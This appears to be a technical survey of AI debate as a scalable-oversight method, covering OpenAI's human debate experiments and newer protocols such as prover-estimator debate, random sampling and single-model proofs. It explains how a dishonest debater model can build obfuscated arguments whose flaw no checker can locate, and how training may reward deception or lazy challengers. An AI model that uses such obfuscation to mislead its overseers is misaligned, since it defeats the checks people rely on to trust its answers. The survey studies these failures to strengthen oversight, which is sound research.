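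A reader suggested that both debaters write out their whole arguments first and then quote from each other's. Barnes and Christiano said this was close to how they would run debates in practice, and agreed that it would work, but only for arguments short enough to write down. Debate limited to such arguments can solve much less than PSPACE, and is close to what a full trace already provides.

### OpenAI's debates between people

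Their doubts came from experiments at OpenAI. In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues had two people debate a question that both understood well, in front of a judge who didn't. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They set the target that high because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage.

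The first debates were free exchanges of short messages. Judges recruited online tended to rush. But even very capable, motivated judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour, didn't reach reliable verdicts, mainly because dishonest debaters evaded questions. In a debate about a melting iceberg, for example, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question.

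Barnes and colleagues then added more structure. Each debater supported an answer with two to four brief claims and could object to the other's claims. The next round was about one disputed claim, and the last round decided the debate. These rules made it harder to change the subject, but dishonest debaters began to exploit ambiguous words.

In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, whose displacement doesn't change, or only the ice, whose displacement does increase. The debater could switch meanings depending on which claim was challenged. Cross-examination makes the debater choose one meaning, and either choice leaves part of the argument false. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several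 debates.

By the end of 2020, the researchers had changed the rules to deal with several smaller problems too.

| Problem | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Each claim is true, but together they mislead | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| A debater keeps returning to the same question | Choosing the next topic costs a few points |
| The puzzle itself is unclear | Someone who can't see the debate explains what it means |
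| Judges don't pay attention | Judges must first pass a test of critical reasoning |

None of these changes helped when the honest debater couldn't find the flaw. Barnes once argued both sides of a puzzle about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. She was confident that without friction it must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side appealed to Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply a higher pressure in one pipe, and so a longer jet. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but couldn't say which step failed.

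A judge might still have preferred the argument about perpetual motion. But the judge would have had to weigh two whole arguments, which is much harder for a non-expert than checking one small claim.

Barnes and Christiano later reported that they could apparently build arguments like this for every physics question they were studying, including puzzles about a circular train track and a ball on a string. They laid out each argument as a tree, with every claim supported by smaller ones. Nobody could tell which side of the early branches contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easier way to find it than examining every claim.

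Honest arguments looked much the same. Some contained about 30 claims before half the tree was filled in. In these arguments, the two sides' final claims often differed so little that a judge would have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

These examples show that people can build such arguments, but not how often the arguments win. Barnes and Christiano also hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

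### How to build an obfuscated argument

The dishonest debater picks a related claim that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the claim is true and that it supports the answer. This method requires no special knowledge of what is true.

Suppose caffeine doesn't help students learn, and both models know this from a large new trial. The simulator argues:

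1. Students in the earlier trials who took caffeine slept as long as the others.
2. If they slept as long as the others, then caffeine helps students learn.

In formal logic, an "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The second claim is therefore false if the students did sleep as long, and the first is false if they didn't. Exactly one of the two is wrong, but a challenger that doesn't know how long the students slept can't tell which.

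The simulator can split each claim again. Two rounds of splitting give four claims, one of them false, and ten rounds give 1,024. If a person could judge each of those 1,024 claims, the challenger could check them all and find the false one. After 40 rounds there would be about a trillion claims, too many to check.

An argument can also contain many hidden errors. Barnes and colleagues describe a dispute about a count, such as the number of primes in a long range, where the models can count exactly only over short stretches. Suppose the simulator's total is 1,000 too high, and it spreads the excess evenly each time it halves the range. If the challenger has to guess which half to dispute, each guess halves the expected error in the disputed range. After 20 rounds the expected error is about 0.001, so the simulator's count for the final stretch is almost certainly right when the checker counts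 it.

### Whether to accept an argument with an unlocated flaw

In Irving and colleagues' original design, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered. Irving's rule favours the honest debater as long as that debater can find the flaw.

If the checker accepts every argument in which nobody has named a false step, a simulator can win by obfuscating, and training will reward it for that. If the checker instead rejects any argument that the challenger insists has a flaw somewhere, a dishonest challenger can defeat any long argument, even a good one, by making that claim.

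Both situations can arise when the question is whether RSA-2048 is prime. An honest simulator argues that it isn't, using a primality test and a proof that the test works. A dishonest challenger replies that some step of the proof must be wrong but that it can't tell which. A dishonest simulator argues that the number is prime by splitting the possible divisors into ranges and claiming that no range contains an actual divisor, and an honest challenger gives the same reply. Any step the checker picks from the honest argument will be correct, and a step picked from the dishonest one almost certainly will be too.

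Checking steps at random separates sound arguments from flawed ones only in some cases. If one step in a million is false, 300 random checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it. If the conclusion could be wrong only when at least 1% of the steps were false, the same 300 checks would have at least a 95% chance of finding a false step whenever the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano therefore concluded that people can trust an argument if it is short enough to search, or if its conclusion holds unless the argument has many flaws.

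Having debaters attach a confidence level to each claim doesn't expose an obfuscated argument. Irving and colleagues suggested this method so that an opponent could attack only overconfident claims. Suppose the simulator divides the possible divisors into a million equally likely ranges and states 99.9999% confidence that each range contains no divisor. None of these confidence levels is too high. A checker who treated the claims as independent would calculate about a 37% chance that all of them are true, but the chance is zero given the information available to both models.

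Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 would cause trouble. The proof that a primality test works is short enough to check in full, and the honest side could explain that finding a factor is much harder than finding a mistake in that proof. They see no such clear difference in difficulty in the physics arguments. An expert may sense that one approach to a problem will get messy, but that sense comes from having solved many similar problems, and a debater can't prove it to a judge step by step.

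Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate as a remedy in 2025. The protocol, by design, rejects some true arguments because it can't distinguish them from false ones of the same form.

### How common the problem might be

Barnes and Christiano expected this problem to matter a great deal. They thought experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more answers than they can support with an explicit argument that a layperson could check. A model that has learned from large amounts of data may be in the same position. Its concepts could give it the right answer at once but not help it find the flaw in a long argument written in someone else's terms. They expected amplification to have a similar weakness, since a model may split a question into parts that it doesn't know how to answer, and the resulting tree of subquestions can look just like a good one.

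Brown-Cohen and colleagues call obfuscation "a likely attractor state in some settings", meaning that training may tend to lead models towards it. Their evidence is that obfuscation arose naturally in OpenAI's experiments. But the participants were a small group of people deliberately looking for ways to break the rules, so the experiments provide little evidence of how often a model in training would discover the strategy.

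Some readers of the 2020 report were less convinced. One wondered whether the finding was specific to physics, and Barnes and Christiano replied that the strategy might come more easily to models than to people. Another argued that most bad arguments outside science persist because people start from different assumptions, and that finding a faulty step wouldn't fix this.

A dishonest debater can also benefit when the flaw in its argument is known. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes misleading arguments that are quick to make but slow to refute. The debate may end, or the judge may lose patience, before the honest side has finished. More time would solve that problem, but a few more rounds wouldn't help a challenger that can't factor RSA-2048.

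A critic can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where, and recent tests of critics show a milder version of this problem. In Kong and colleagues' study, for example, GPT-5.5 rejected some invalid proofs for the wrong reasons. Experts had located the flaws in those proofs, so a better critic could have found them too, whereas no critic with similar computing power could find the flaw in a true obfuscated argument.

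The kind of task matters more than how often obfuscation occurs overall. Both models can go through all 1,024 lines of the caffeine review, so obfuscation isn't a problem there. It becomes a problem when a developer lets the simulator replace lines with summaries that the challenger doesn't have the resources to expand.

### Signs of an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano considered whether two features might identify these arguments. The arguments don't follow the reasoning that led the debater to its answer, and they are long and fail if any single part fails. Honest arguments can have both features, because an honest expert who reached an answer by intuition has to construct a different, longer argument for the judge.

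The challenger's behaviour is more informative. A reader of the 2020 report noticed that in the argument about the ball, the honest debater had doubted every part equally, as someone would if they knew only that the conclusion was false. An operator can look for this pattern by asking the challenger how likely each part is to be wrong and running it several times.

| What the operator measures | When the challenger can find the flaw | When the argument is obfuscated |
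|---|---|---|
| Challenger's probability that the conclusion is false | High | High |
| Its probabilities that each supporting claim is false | Concentrated on one or two claims | Spread almost evenly |
| The claim it disputes on repeated runs | Usually the same | Varies |
| Its success as arguments get longer | Fairly steady | Falls towards the rate for guessing |

For 8,051, the challenger would assign a 100% probability to the conclusion being false and a 25% probability to the error being in each of the four ranges. If it had identified 83 as a factor, it would assign 100% to the last range.

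When nobody knows the answer to a question, this pattern is only a reason for suspicion. A challenger could produce it dishonestly, to discredit a good argument, or honestly, because it wrongly believes that a true conclusion is false. The operator can also ask separate copies of the simulator how it knows each claim. If the simulator's only reason for saying that no number from 46 to 67 is a divisor is that it needs the claim, it is in no better position than the challenger to judge whether the claim is true. But the simulator may have learned to invent other reasons.

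Questions with known answers allow a firmer test. The operator can assign the simulator a false answer, limit both models' computing power, and gradually make the problem larger. Factoring works well because the operator can multiply two primes and so knows where the false claim must be. With four equally likely ranges in each round, a challenger that is only guessing will follow the error through three rounds once in 64 attempts. If its success rate falls to that level while it still reports that the number isn't prime, the problem has become too large for it to find the flaw.

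## Protocols for arguments too long to write out

A challenger facing an obfuscated argument may be certain that the conclusion is false but unable to identify the false claim. Three newer protocols remove this requirement. In prover-estimator debate, the challenger only estimates how likely the claims are to be true. In a protocol from October 2026, it picks a claim at random. Another 2026 protocol has no challenger, so one model proves its answer alone. For the most part, all three need a conclusion that still holds if a few of its supporting claims are wrong.

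### Betting against the challenger's estimates

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in June 2025. In July 2026 they corrected an error in its definition of stability and in the main theorem. The simulator is the prover, and the challenger is the estimator. In the corrected version, a debate runs as follows:

1. The simulator answers the question yes or no, and the challenger states its probability that the answer is yes. A program draws yes or no with that probability. If the draw matches the simulator's answer, the simulator gets a small reward.
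2. The simulator says whether the challenger's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. The challenger gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims, and the program draws one combination.
4. The drawn combination makes the current claim true or false, which settles the simulator's bet from step 2.
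5. The simulator picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. After *d* rounds of splitting, the simulator bets once more, and a person judges the remaining claim.

Suppose the challenger gave a claim a probability of 30% and the simulator said this was too low. If the claim comes out true, the simulator gains 0.7 times the stake for that round. If it comes out false, the simulator loses 0.3 times the stake. The challenger loses whatever the simulator gains.

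The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, where ρ measures how easily small errors overturn the argument. With ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, the opening reward is 1/256, and the stakes are 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4 for the bets on the three splits and 1 for the bet on the person's verdict.

The simulator gains nothing from obfuscation under these rules. Suppose it claims that 8,051 is prime and splits the claim into the same four ranges as before. The challenger knows from a quick test that the number isn't prime, so it gives the main claim a probability of 0. It doesn't know which range contains the divisor, so it gives 25% to each of the four combinations in which exactly one subclaim is false. Each subclaim is then 75% likely to be true.

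These probabilities are consistent, because every combination the program can draw makes the main claim false. To gain anything, the simulator must find a subclaim whose probability is wrong in a direction it can predict. If it picks a range and bets that 75% is too low, it gains 0.25 times the stake when the range has no divisor and loses 0.75 times the stake when it has one. Three of the four ranges have no divisor, so a simulator that guesses breaks even on average, whichever way it bets.

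*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares such an argument to a code change that puts all its logic into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even the programmer may not know where they are. A simulator that knew where the bugs were, or that had found the divisor 83, could win its bets. Irving told a reader that the protocol therefore needs some guarantee that the challenger knows what the simulator knows. Such a guarantee is plausible when the two are copies of one model, but not when the simulator is a stronger model.

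In the general case (Theorem 6.1), a simulator that answers every question and subclaim correctly, with stable arguments, gets an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any challenger. If a simulator answers only a fraction *s* of questions correctly, some challenger can limit its average reward to *s*/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. The challenger can make η smaller by computing more.

### Why a fragile argument loses

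A split is ρ-stable if replacing the true answers to its subclaims with random ones, each wrong with probability at most ε, changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. This must hold for every ε, even when the errors are correlated. Stability resembles the Lipschitz condition for varying human answers, but it applies separately to every split in the debate.

If a claim is true when most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong to reverse the majority. If 17 of the 66, chosen at random each time, are always wrong, the conclusion always changes, though each study is wrong only 17/66 of the time, or about 26%. So ρ is 66/17, or about 4. A claim that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true is more fragile. If one of the ten, chosen at random each time, is always wrong, the conclusion always changes, though each subclaim is wrong only 10% of the time,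 so ρ is 10.

Stability makes the challenger lose more than it gains by lying about a true answer. Suppose ρ is 4 at every split, and the challenger gives a true main claim a probability of 0. This saves it the opening reward of 1/256. If its probabilities at the first split are honest, the drawn combination makes the claim true, and the simulator collects 1/64. To avoid this, the challenger must also be wrong about the subclaims, by at least 25 percentage points on one of them, and the simulator picks that one. If the challenger then tells the truth at the second split, it loses a quarter of 1/16, or 1/64. If it keeps lying, its error can shrink to 1/16 and then 1/64, but the stakes grow to 1/4 and then 1. The challenger therefore loses at least 1/64 wherever the lie ends, four times what it saved.

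The challenger can gain by rejecting a true answer if every claim needs all ten of its subclaims to be true but the stakes are still set for ρ = 4. It can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which makes it wrong by only 10 percentage points on each. After three splits its error is 1/1,000, so it loses 1/1,000 from the person's verdict, less than the 1/256 it avoided losing.

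It has also behaved just as it did with 8,051, where the answer was false. But an honest simulator, which knows that every subclaim is true, still earns 1/1,000 on average, while the obfuscating one earns nothing. In practice, detecting so small a difference would take a great many debates.

For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Without stability, good arguments may fail, but debaters still don't benefit from giving false answers. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of arguments that may fail, since one bad step can invalidate a proof. The researchers suggest that a future protocol could require machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest.

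Barnes, who described obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the theory in comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. But Barnes thought it shouldn't change views much on whether the problem affects this kind of oversight. The hard part was always keeping the honest arguments that look obfuscated, and Barnes didn't think the protocol solved the original examples. Irving agreed with Barnes's overall assessment. Another researcher, Jacob Pfau, thought the result should change the minds of most people who knew about the problem.

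Barnes was commenting on the 2025 definition, and understood it to require an error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims. The corrected definition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so it allows more arguments. But when every subclaim has to be true, ρ still equals the number of subclaims.

A simulator can sometimes make a fragile argument stable by supporting each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and taking the majority result. For a large code change, it would need to supply enough tests that no single one is decisive. The protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent, and a mistake about independence does affect safety here, because trials that use the same badly designed exam could make a false conclusion look well supported.

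Some knowledge may not fit this form. Barnes mentions a model that has learned to translate a language without being taught. It could translate a sentence correctly and still have no short, stable argument for its translation that a person could follow.

### The cost of the estimates

The challenger's probabilities have to cover 2^*q* combinations of subclaims. The bound on its computation in Theorem 6.1 therefore includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which grows exponentially with *q*.

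| Subclaims per split (*q*) | 2^(3*q*) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64 |
| 3 | 512 |
| 5 | 32,768 |
| 10 | About 1.1 billion |
| 99 | About 2.5 × 10⁸⁹ |

This rules out a vote among 99 studies in a single split, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a majority of published studies as an example of a stable argument. Splits have to stay small. If three pieces of evidence all support a claim and any two would be enough, ρ is only 1.5 and the factor is 512.

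The reward for honesty is also small. With ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, a right answer is guaranteed a reward of only 1/256 per debate, while one mistaken human verdict in the last round can change the reward by 1. With the three-part majority, the guaranteed reward is about 1/5.

Theorem 6.2 describes what training should produce if it works. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the simulator commits to a strategy chosen with the challenger's best response in mind. For the simulator to be right on at least 95% of questions when ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, its arguments must be stable on all but 1 in 25,600 questions, and it must be able to answer every subclaim on all but 1 in 25,600. The margin η also has to be 1/25,600. Since the challenger's computation grows with 1/η², this multiplies it by about 655 million.

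These figures come from an upper bound, so a real challenger may need far less. But the proof shows only that a good challenger exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct it with a training process that nobody could run, because each step requires the true answers.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train both models in practice. They used multiple-choice questions about long passages and started both models from Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight model. Stronger models, including GPT-5-mini, gave verdicts in place of the person. They trained the challenger after every batch of debates to make its probabilities match these verdicts, and the simulator after every fifth batch.

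Neither the challenger nor the simulator learned much. The challenger's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the simulator's average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the challenger's probabilities were all close to 50%.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, rather than to scale alone. Their experiment is weak evidence for that, because the simulator hardly changed from its starting point and the incentives had little chance to affect it. The models were also too weak to split a claim sensibly, and the debates were shallow and included no deliberately obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou don't regard the result as a refutation of the protocol.

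### Drawing a subclaim at random

Li and colleagues keep the requirement of stability but do without the probabilities. Their protocol starts from an agreed rule for drawing a conclusion from subclaims, such as "the claim is true if most of the 99 studies support it". At each level:

1. The simulator splits the claim and answers every subclaim. If its answers don't imply the claim under the rule, it loses.
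2. The challenger calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the result exceeds an agreed limit, the simulator loses.
3. Otherwise, the challenger draws one subclaim at random, using weights from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

At the lowest level, a person judges the remaining claim. The simulator wins if its answer matches the verdict.

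The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims for which reversing every answer would change the conclusion. The challenger assigns weights to the subclaims, making the sum of all the weights as small as possible while giving every sensitive block a total weight of at least 1. That smallest sum is the fractional block sensitivity. It is the same quantity as ρ in the definition of stability, except that the challenger calculates it from the simulator's stated answers, which may be false.

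If the simulator's conclusion is false, correcting the subclaims it answered wrongly would change the conclusion, so those subclaims form a sensitive block. Their weights therefore add up to at least 1, out of a total of ρ. If the challenger draws a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, it has at least a 1/ρ chance of drawing one that the simulator answered wrongly.

In the 99-study vote with 66 in favour, every set of 17 supporting studies is a sensitive block. Each supporting study gets a weight of 1/17, so the total is again about 4. If the majority is actually against the claim, at least 17 of the 66 answers are wrong, and a random draw finds one at least 26% of the time. With only 50 in favour, a single wrong answer reverses the majority, so each supporting study needs a weight of 1. ρ is then 50, and the chance of drawing a wrong answer may be as low as 2%.

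The weights can differ. Suppose the claim also requires that the exams in these studies measured learning, and the simulator outputs that they did. That subclaim is a sensitive block by itself, so it gets a weight of 1, while the 66 studies keep their weights of 1/17. The challenger then picks the exam subclaim 20% of the time and each supporting study about 1% of the time. With equal weights, it would pick the exam subclaim 1.5% of the time.

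Over *d* levels, one run has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of exposing a false answer. The table compares the work required for three levels, with each claim depending on 99 others.

| Method | ρ | Size of the search | Chance that one run exposes a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 66 of 99 in favour at every split | About 4 | 4³ = 64 | At least 1 in 64 |
| Sampling, 50 of 99 in favour at every split | 50 | 50³ = 125,000 | At least 1 in 125,000 |
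| Examining every claim at the lowest level | Not used | 99³ = 970,299 | Certain |

In the first case, about 190 runs would expose a false answer with 95% probability, but the second would take about 375,000. An operator who sets the limit at 4 never has to do those 375,000 runs, because the simulator loses as soon as it presents such a close vote. This rule may reject a true conclusion, as prover-estimator debate does. Li and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that people should be suspicious of any argument that relies on fuzzy judgements and would fail if one of them changed.

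The operator also has to limit the number of levels. The obfuscated argument about RSA-2048 splits into four ranges at each level, so ρ is only 4, but it has 512 levels. One run would have about a 1 in 10³⁰⁸ chance of exposing the false answer.

Within those limits, the guarantees are stronger than in prover-estimator debate. They hold for each question, whereas that protocol controls errors only on average over many questions. Each model's best strategy is also to follow the protocol honestly, whatever the other does, which makes training simpler. The challenger doesn't need to know whether any subclaim is true, and for a rule as simple as a majority vote, an ordinary program could replace the trained challenger. The simulator still has to answer every subclaim correctly, and one run through three levels of 99 has 297 of them.

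The protocol assumes that people don't make mistakes about the claims at the lowest level, which matters a great deal when it is run many times. If people are wrong about 1% of those claims, an honest simulator will lose at least one of 190 runs about 85% of the time. Comparing loss rates doesn't help much to tell the simulators apart, since a dishonest one may lose only 1.6% of runs and an honest one would lose about 1%. Asking three people and taking the majority would cut the error rate to about 0.03% if their mistakes were independent, and an honest simulator would then lose at least one of the 190 runs only about 5% of the time. In the discussion of prover-estimator debate, a reader asked about biases that people share, and Irving replied that they could make the result unsafe even if someone followed every branch of the argument.

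### Why no black-box protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound. Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the claims at the lowest level are all different, and the overseer can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. The overseer then needs at least (1 − 2*e*)ρᵈ questions to be right with probability 1 − *e*, where d is the number of levels. For 95% reliability over three levels, the minimum is 58 questions when ρ is 4 and 112,500 when ρ is 50.

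The proof uses two hypothetical worlds that differ in a few human judgements, so that the conclusion is true in one and false in the other. If ρ is high, there is always a set of judgements that would reverse the conclusion but that the overseer rarely asks about. Until the overseer asks about one of them, the two worlds look identical. This holds even if the overseer can see the whole argument, has an honest challenger and can question the simulator as much as it likes.

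The bound counts the challenger's questions as well as the person's. It is therefore consistent with the full-trace protocol, in which a person answers at most one query but the challenger consults its model of human judgement throughout the trace. The two models and the person can divide this work differently, but they still have to search a fragile argument.

All the theory described so far treats human judgement as a black box. According to Li and colleagues, the lower bound means further progress on this class of problems requires relaxing that assumption. They consider it implausible that anyone could read the "code" of human judgement, as methods like those behind IP = PSPACE would require. Weaker kinds of structure might be enough. For example, if a statistician who rejects one trial for lacking a control group would reject every such trial, their answer about one also gives their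 answer about the rest.

Real models already know regularities of this kind, so they may do better than the bound on actual questions. The bound shows only that no protocol can guarantee doing better for every possible pattern of judgement. Barnes hopes for a protocol that can recognise when the models understand an argument well enough to go straight to any flaw, but neither protocol does this yet.

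### One model and a spot check

Chen and colleagues presented their single-model proofs at ICML in 2026. They work mainly with computations that are ε-robust, meaning that the result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. One of their protocols for this case has four steps:

1. The simulator runs the whole computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer. It sends the checker a hash of this list, which fixes the entries.
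2. It gives a short cryptographic proof that it has a list matching the hash, and that the computation reaches the claimed result with those answers.
3. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random. The simulator reveals them, and the checker compares the answers with those of a real person.
4. The checker accepts if everything matches.

If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the spot check of 2/ε answers misses every wrong one with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is less than 14%. With ε at 5%, the checker needs 40 human answers, and 90 would reduce the chance of a miss to about 1%. These numbers don't depend on the length of the list.

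The robustness requirement is hard to meet, however. The caffeine review uses 400 human verdicts, and 5% of those is 20. A simulator could exclude all 20 trials that belong in the review by changing one verdict on each, so the review isn't 5%-robust. If changing four well-chosen verdicts could reverse the review's conclusion, ε has to be below 1%, and the checker needs more than 200 of the 400 verdicts.

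Li and colleagues point out that robustness implies low fractional block sensitivity, with an equal weight on every answer. Unequal weights can concentrate the checks on the answers that matter most. But Li and colleagues' protocol splits an argument during the debate, while Chen and colleagues need a complete description of the computation at the start, so each approach covers cases the other doesn't.

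The protocol above also assumes that the simulator can't break the hash function. Chen and colleagues give two other protocols that hold even against a simulator with unlimited computing power. These take more rounds, and the checker's computing time grows with the length of the computation, although a program can do that part of the work.

These protocols face an extra difficulty when later questions depend on earlier answers, as when the result of a search determines which studies to screen. A dishonest simulator could adjust the earlier answers to suit whatever the checker asks about later. To prevent this, the simulator first sends a checksum for each stage, a short code calculated from the full list of that stage's questions and answers. Only one list close to the true one can match the checksum, so the simulator can't switch between several.

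Chen and colleagues also cover computations that aren't robust, provided the oracle has a simple algebraic form. Suppose every answer lies on a curve given by a polynomial of low degree. Two different straight lines meet at most once, and two different curves of degree *D* meet at most *D* times. If the simulator's answers lie on the wrong curve, comparing them with the oracle's at one point, chosen at random from an enormous number, will almost certainly reveal the error, so the checker needs only one query to the oracle.

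Any fixed database can be encoded this way, so the method might suit a computation that looks up facts in an archive of papers. It doesn't suit human judgement, because the random point usually doesn't correspond to a real question. Chen and colleagues see the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

These proofs remove the need for an honest, equally capable challenger and greatly reduce the checker's work. The simulator still has to run every step and then construct the proof, so the proofs help when an argument is too long for a person or a challenger to go through, but not when it is too long for the simulator. Chen and colleagues haven't tested the protocols in experiments. They leave open which realistic tasks are robust enough, and whether a similar proof could work for a task that nobody knows how to describe as a procedure.

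### Choosing a protocol

When both models can go through every step, the full trace of Brown-Cohen and colleagues remains the best choice for fragile arguments such as proofs. If people's answers vary, the full trace also needs a procedure that isn't very sensitive to those answers. For longer arguments, sampling is easier to carry out than prover-estimator debate and has stronger guarantees, as long as ρᵈ is small enough for the number of runs to be practical.

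| Protocol | When to use it | Work for the models | Human judgements | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Both models can go through every step | Both run the whole procedure | At most 1 if people always agree, many more if they vary | Not feasible for very long procedures |
| Prover-estimator debate | Arguments are stable and each split has only a few subclaims | The simulator follows one path; the challenger's work grows with 2^(3*q*) | 1 per debate, over many debates | Thin reward, and a guarantee only on average |
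| Random sampling | A clear rule combines the subclaims, and ρᵈ is small | The simulator answers the subclaims along one path; the challenger calculates weights | 1 per run, and about 3ρᵈ runs for 95% confidence | Human errors must be much rarer than 1 in ρᵈ |
| Single-model proof, robust computation | No reliable challenger is available, and the result survives a known share ε of wrong answers | The simulator runs every step and proves the result | 2/ε or more | Needs an exact procedure that tolerates errors anywhere |
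| Single-model proof, structured oracle | The answers come from a database in a suitable algebraic form | The simulator runs every step and proves the result | None; 1 query to the encoded database | Doesn't apply to human judgement |

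## Rewarding the two models and testing the whole protocol

A protocol settles a single dispute. To train models with it, a developer rewards the winner, penalises the loser and repeats the process on thousands of questions. With the full trace and pointing, one round could work like this:

1. A program draws a question of the kind the models will meet in use.
2. The simulator writes an answer and a trace, and the program saves both.
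3. The challenger names a line or accepts the trace.
4. If the line is mechanical, a program tests it. If it records a human judgement, a person answers that one query.
5. The winner receives 1 and the loser −1. Reinforcement learning then makes each model's behaviour in that round more likely after a win and less likely after a loss.

The two rewards always add up to zero, so one model can gain only if the other loses. This is called a zero-sum game. The two models can be copies of the same model with different instructions. This arrangement, called self-play, gives each side an opponent that improves as it does.

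Suppose a developer runs 100,000 rounds on reviews as long as the caffeine review, and the challenger disputes a human judgement in 30,000 of them. People then answer 30,000 queries, instead of the 40 million they would face if they answered every screening query. If people's answers vary and a panel of 185 settles each dispute, the total rises to 5.55 million answers, about a seventh of the 40 million.

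### What an unchallenged answer is worth

In deployment, the user trusts an answer unless the challenger objects. Suppose the simulator is wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions, and the challenger objects to 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones.

| Simulator's answer | Challenger accepts | Challenger objects |
|---|---|---|
| Right (900) | 855 | 45 |
| Wrong (100) | 10 | 90 |

Only 10 of the 865 accepted answers (1.2%) are wrong. But if the simulator learns to make only errors that the challenger misses nine times in ten, 90 of 945 accepted answers (9.5%) will be wrong. The user will see fewer objections and might conclude that the system has improved.

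A third of the objections in the table are unfounded. A developer could keep people available to settle every objection, which would take 135 judgements per 1,000 answers and restore the user's trust in most of the 45 right answers that drew an unfounded objection.

The rewards in step 5 would make unfounded objections much more common. A challenger loses 1 whether it accepts a trace or names a correct line. When it can't find an error, it therefore scores no worse by naming a line at random than by accepting the trace, and after enough training it might object to every trace.

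An extra penalty *c* for a failed objection fixes this. If the challenger thinks a line has probability *p* of being wrong, objecting is then better than accepting when

*p* > *c* / (2 + *c*).

With *c* = 0.5, the challenger should object only if it is more than 20% sure, and with *c* = 2, only if it is more than 50% sure. The developer must also decide whether the simulator receives the challenger's penalty as a reward. This keeps the game zero-sum, but the simulator can then gain reward by writing correct lines that look wrong. Giving the penalty to nobody removes that incentive, but the game is no longer zero-sum.

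### Whether training finds the honest strategy

The theorems prove that an honest winning strategy exists. They don't show that a model trained by trial and error will learn it. With fixed human answers and the original rewards, the simulator's results on a question it can answer look like this:

| | Challenger finds any error | Challenger accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator gives the true answer and a correct trace | Simulator wins | Simulator wins |
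| Simulator gives a false answer | Challenger wins | Simulator wins |

The simulator never gets less reward for honesty than for lying, but it gets more only when the challenger is competent. Early in training, the challenger misses most errors, so honesty brings the simulator little extra reward. The challenger, however, can learn to find errors only while the simulator makes them.

Even a competent challenger can stop looking for errors. Developers often give a model a small penalty for long reasoning. If searching a trace incurs a penalty of 0.02, and finding an error changes the challenger's reward from -1 to 1, searching raises its expected reward only when it would expose an error in more than 1% of traces. Once errors become rarer than that, the challenger gets more reward by accepting traces unread, and false answers start to succeed again. A developer can prevent this by planting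 errors in, say, 5% of traces throughout training, so that searching is always worthwhile. The simulator's reward should ignore rounds with planted errors.

The advantage of honesty can also be too small for the simulator to learn quickly in training. Suppose a simulator makes an accidental slip on one line in 1,000, and the challenger finds each slip half the time. An honest 1,024-line trace then wins about 60% of the time. If the simulator adds a deliberate error that the challenger finds only 10% of the time, the trace wins about 54% of the time. Honesty raises the win rate by only about six percentage points, and a false answer may take less work to produce.

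### Different kinds of equilibrium

A strategy is dominant if it does at least as well as every alternative, whatever the opponent does. Honesty is dominant in the table above, but not when human answers vary. If the judge's procedure answers yes two times in three, an honest simulator wins about two thirds of its debates, even against a challenger that never objects. A simulator that states a probability of 1 for every favourable line would beat that challenger every time.

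Prover-estimator debate relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, so its guarantee holds only if the challenger is close to its best response to the current simulator. If the challenger hasn't adapted enough to the current simulator, the simulator can gain reward by giving false answers.

| Protocol | What honesty guarantees | What training has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace, fixed human answers | A win for the side that is right, against any opponent | Both models learn to run the procedure |
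| Full trace, varying answers | At least three wins in five for the side that is right, against any opponent | Both models also learn accurate probabilities |
| Random sampling | The best result available, whatever the other model does | The simulator learns to answer the subclaims |
| Prover-estimator debate | A positive average reward if arguments are stable | The challenger learns to respond almost optimally as the simulator changes |

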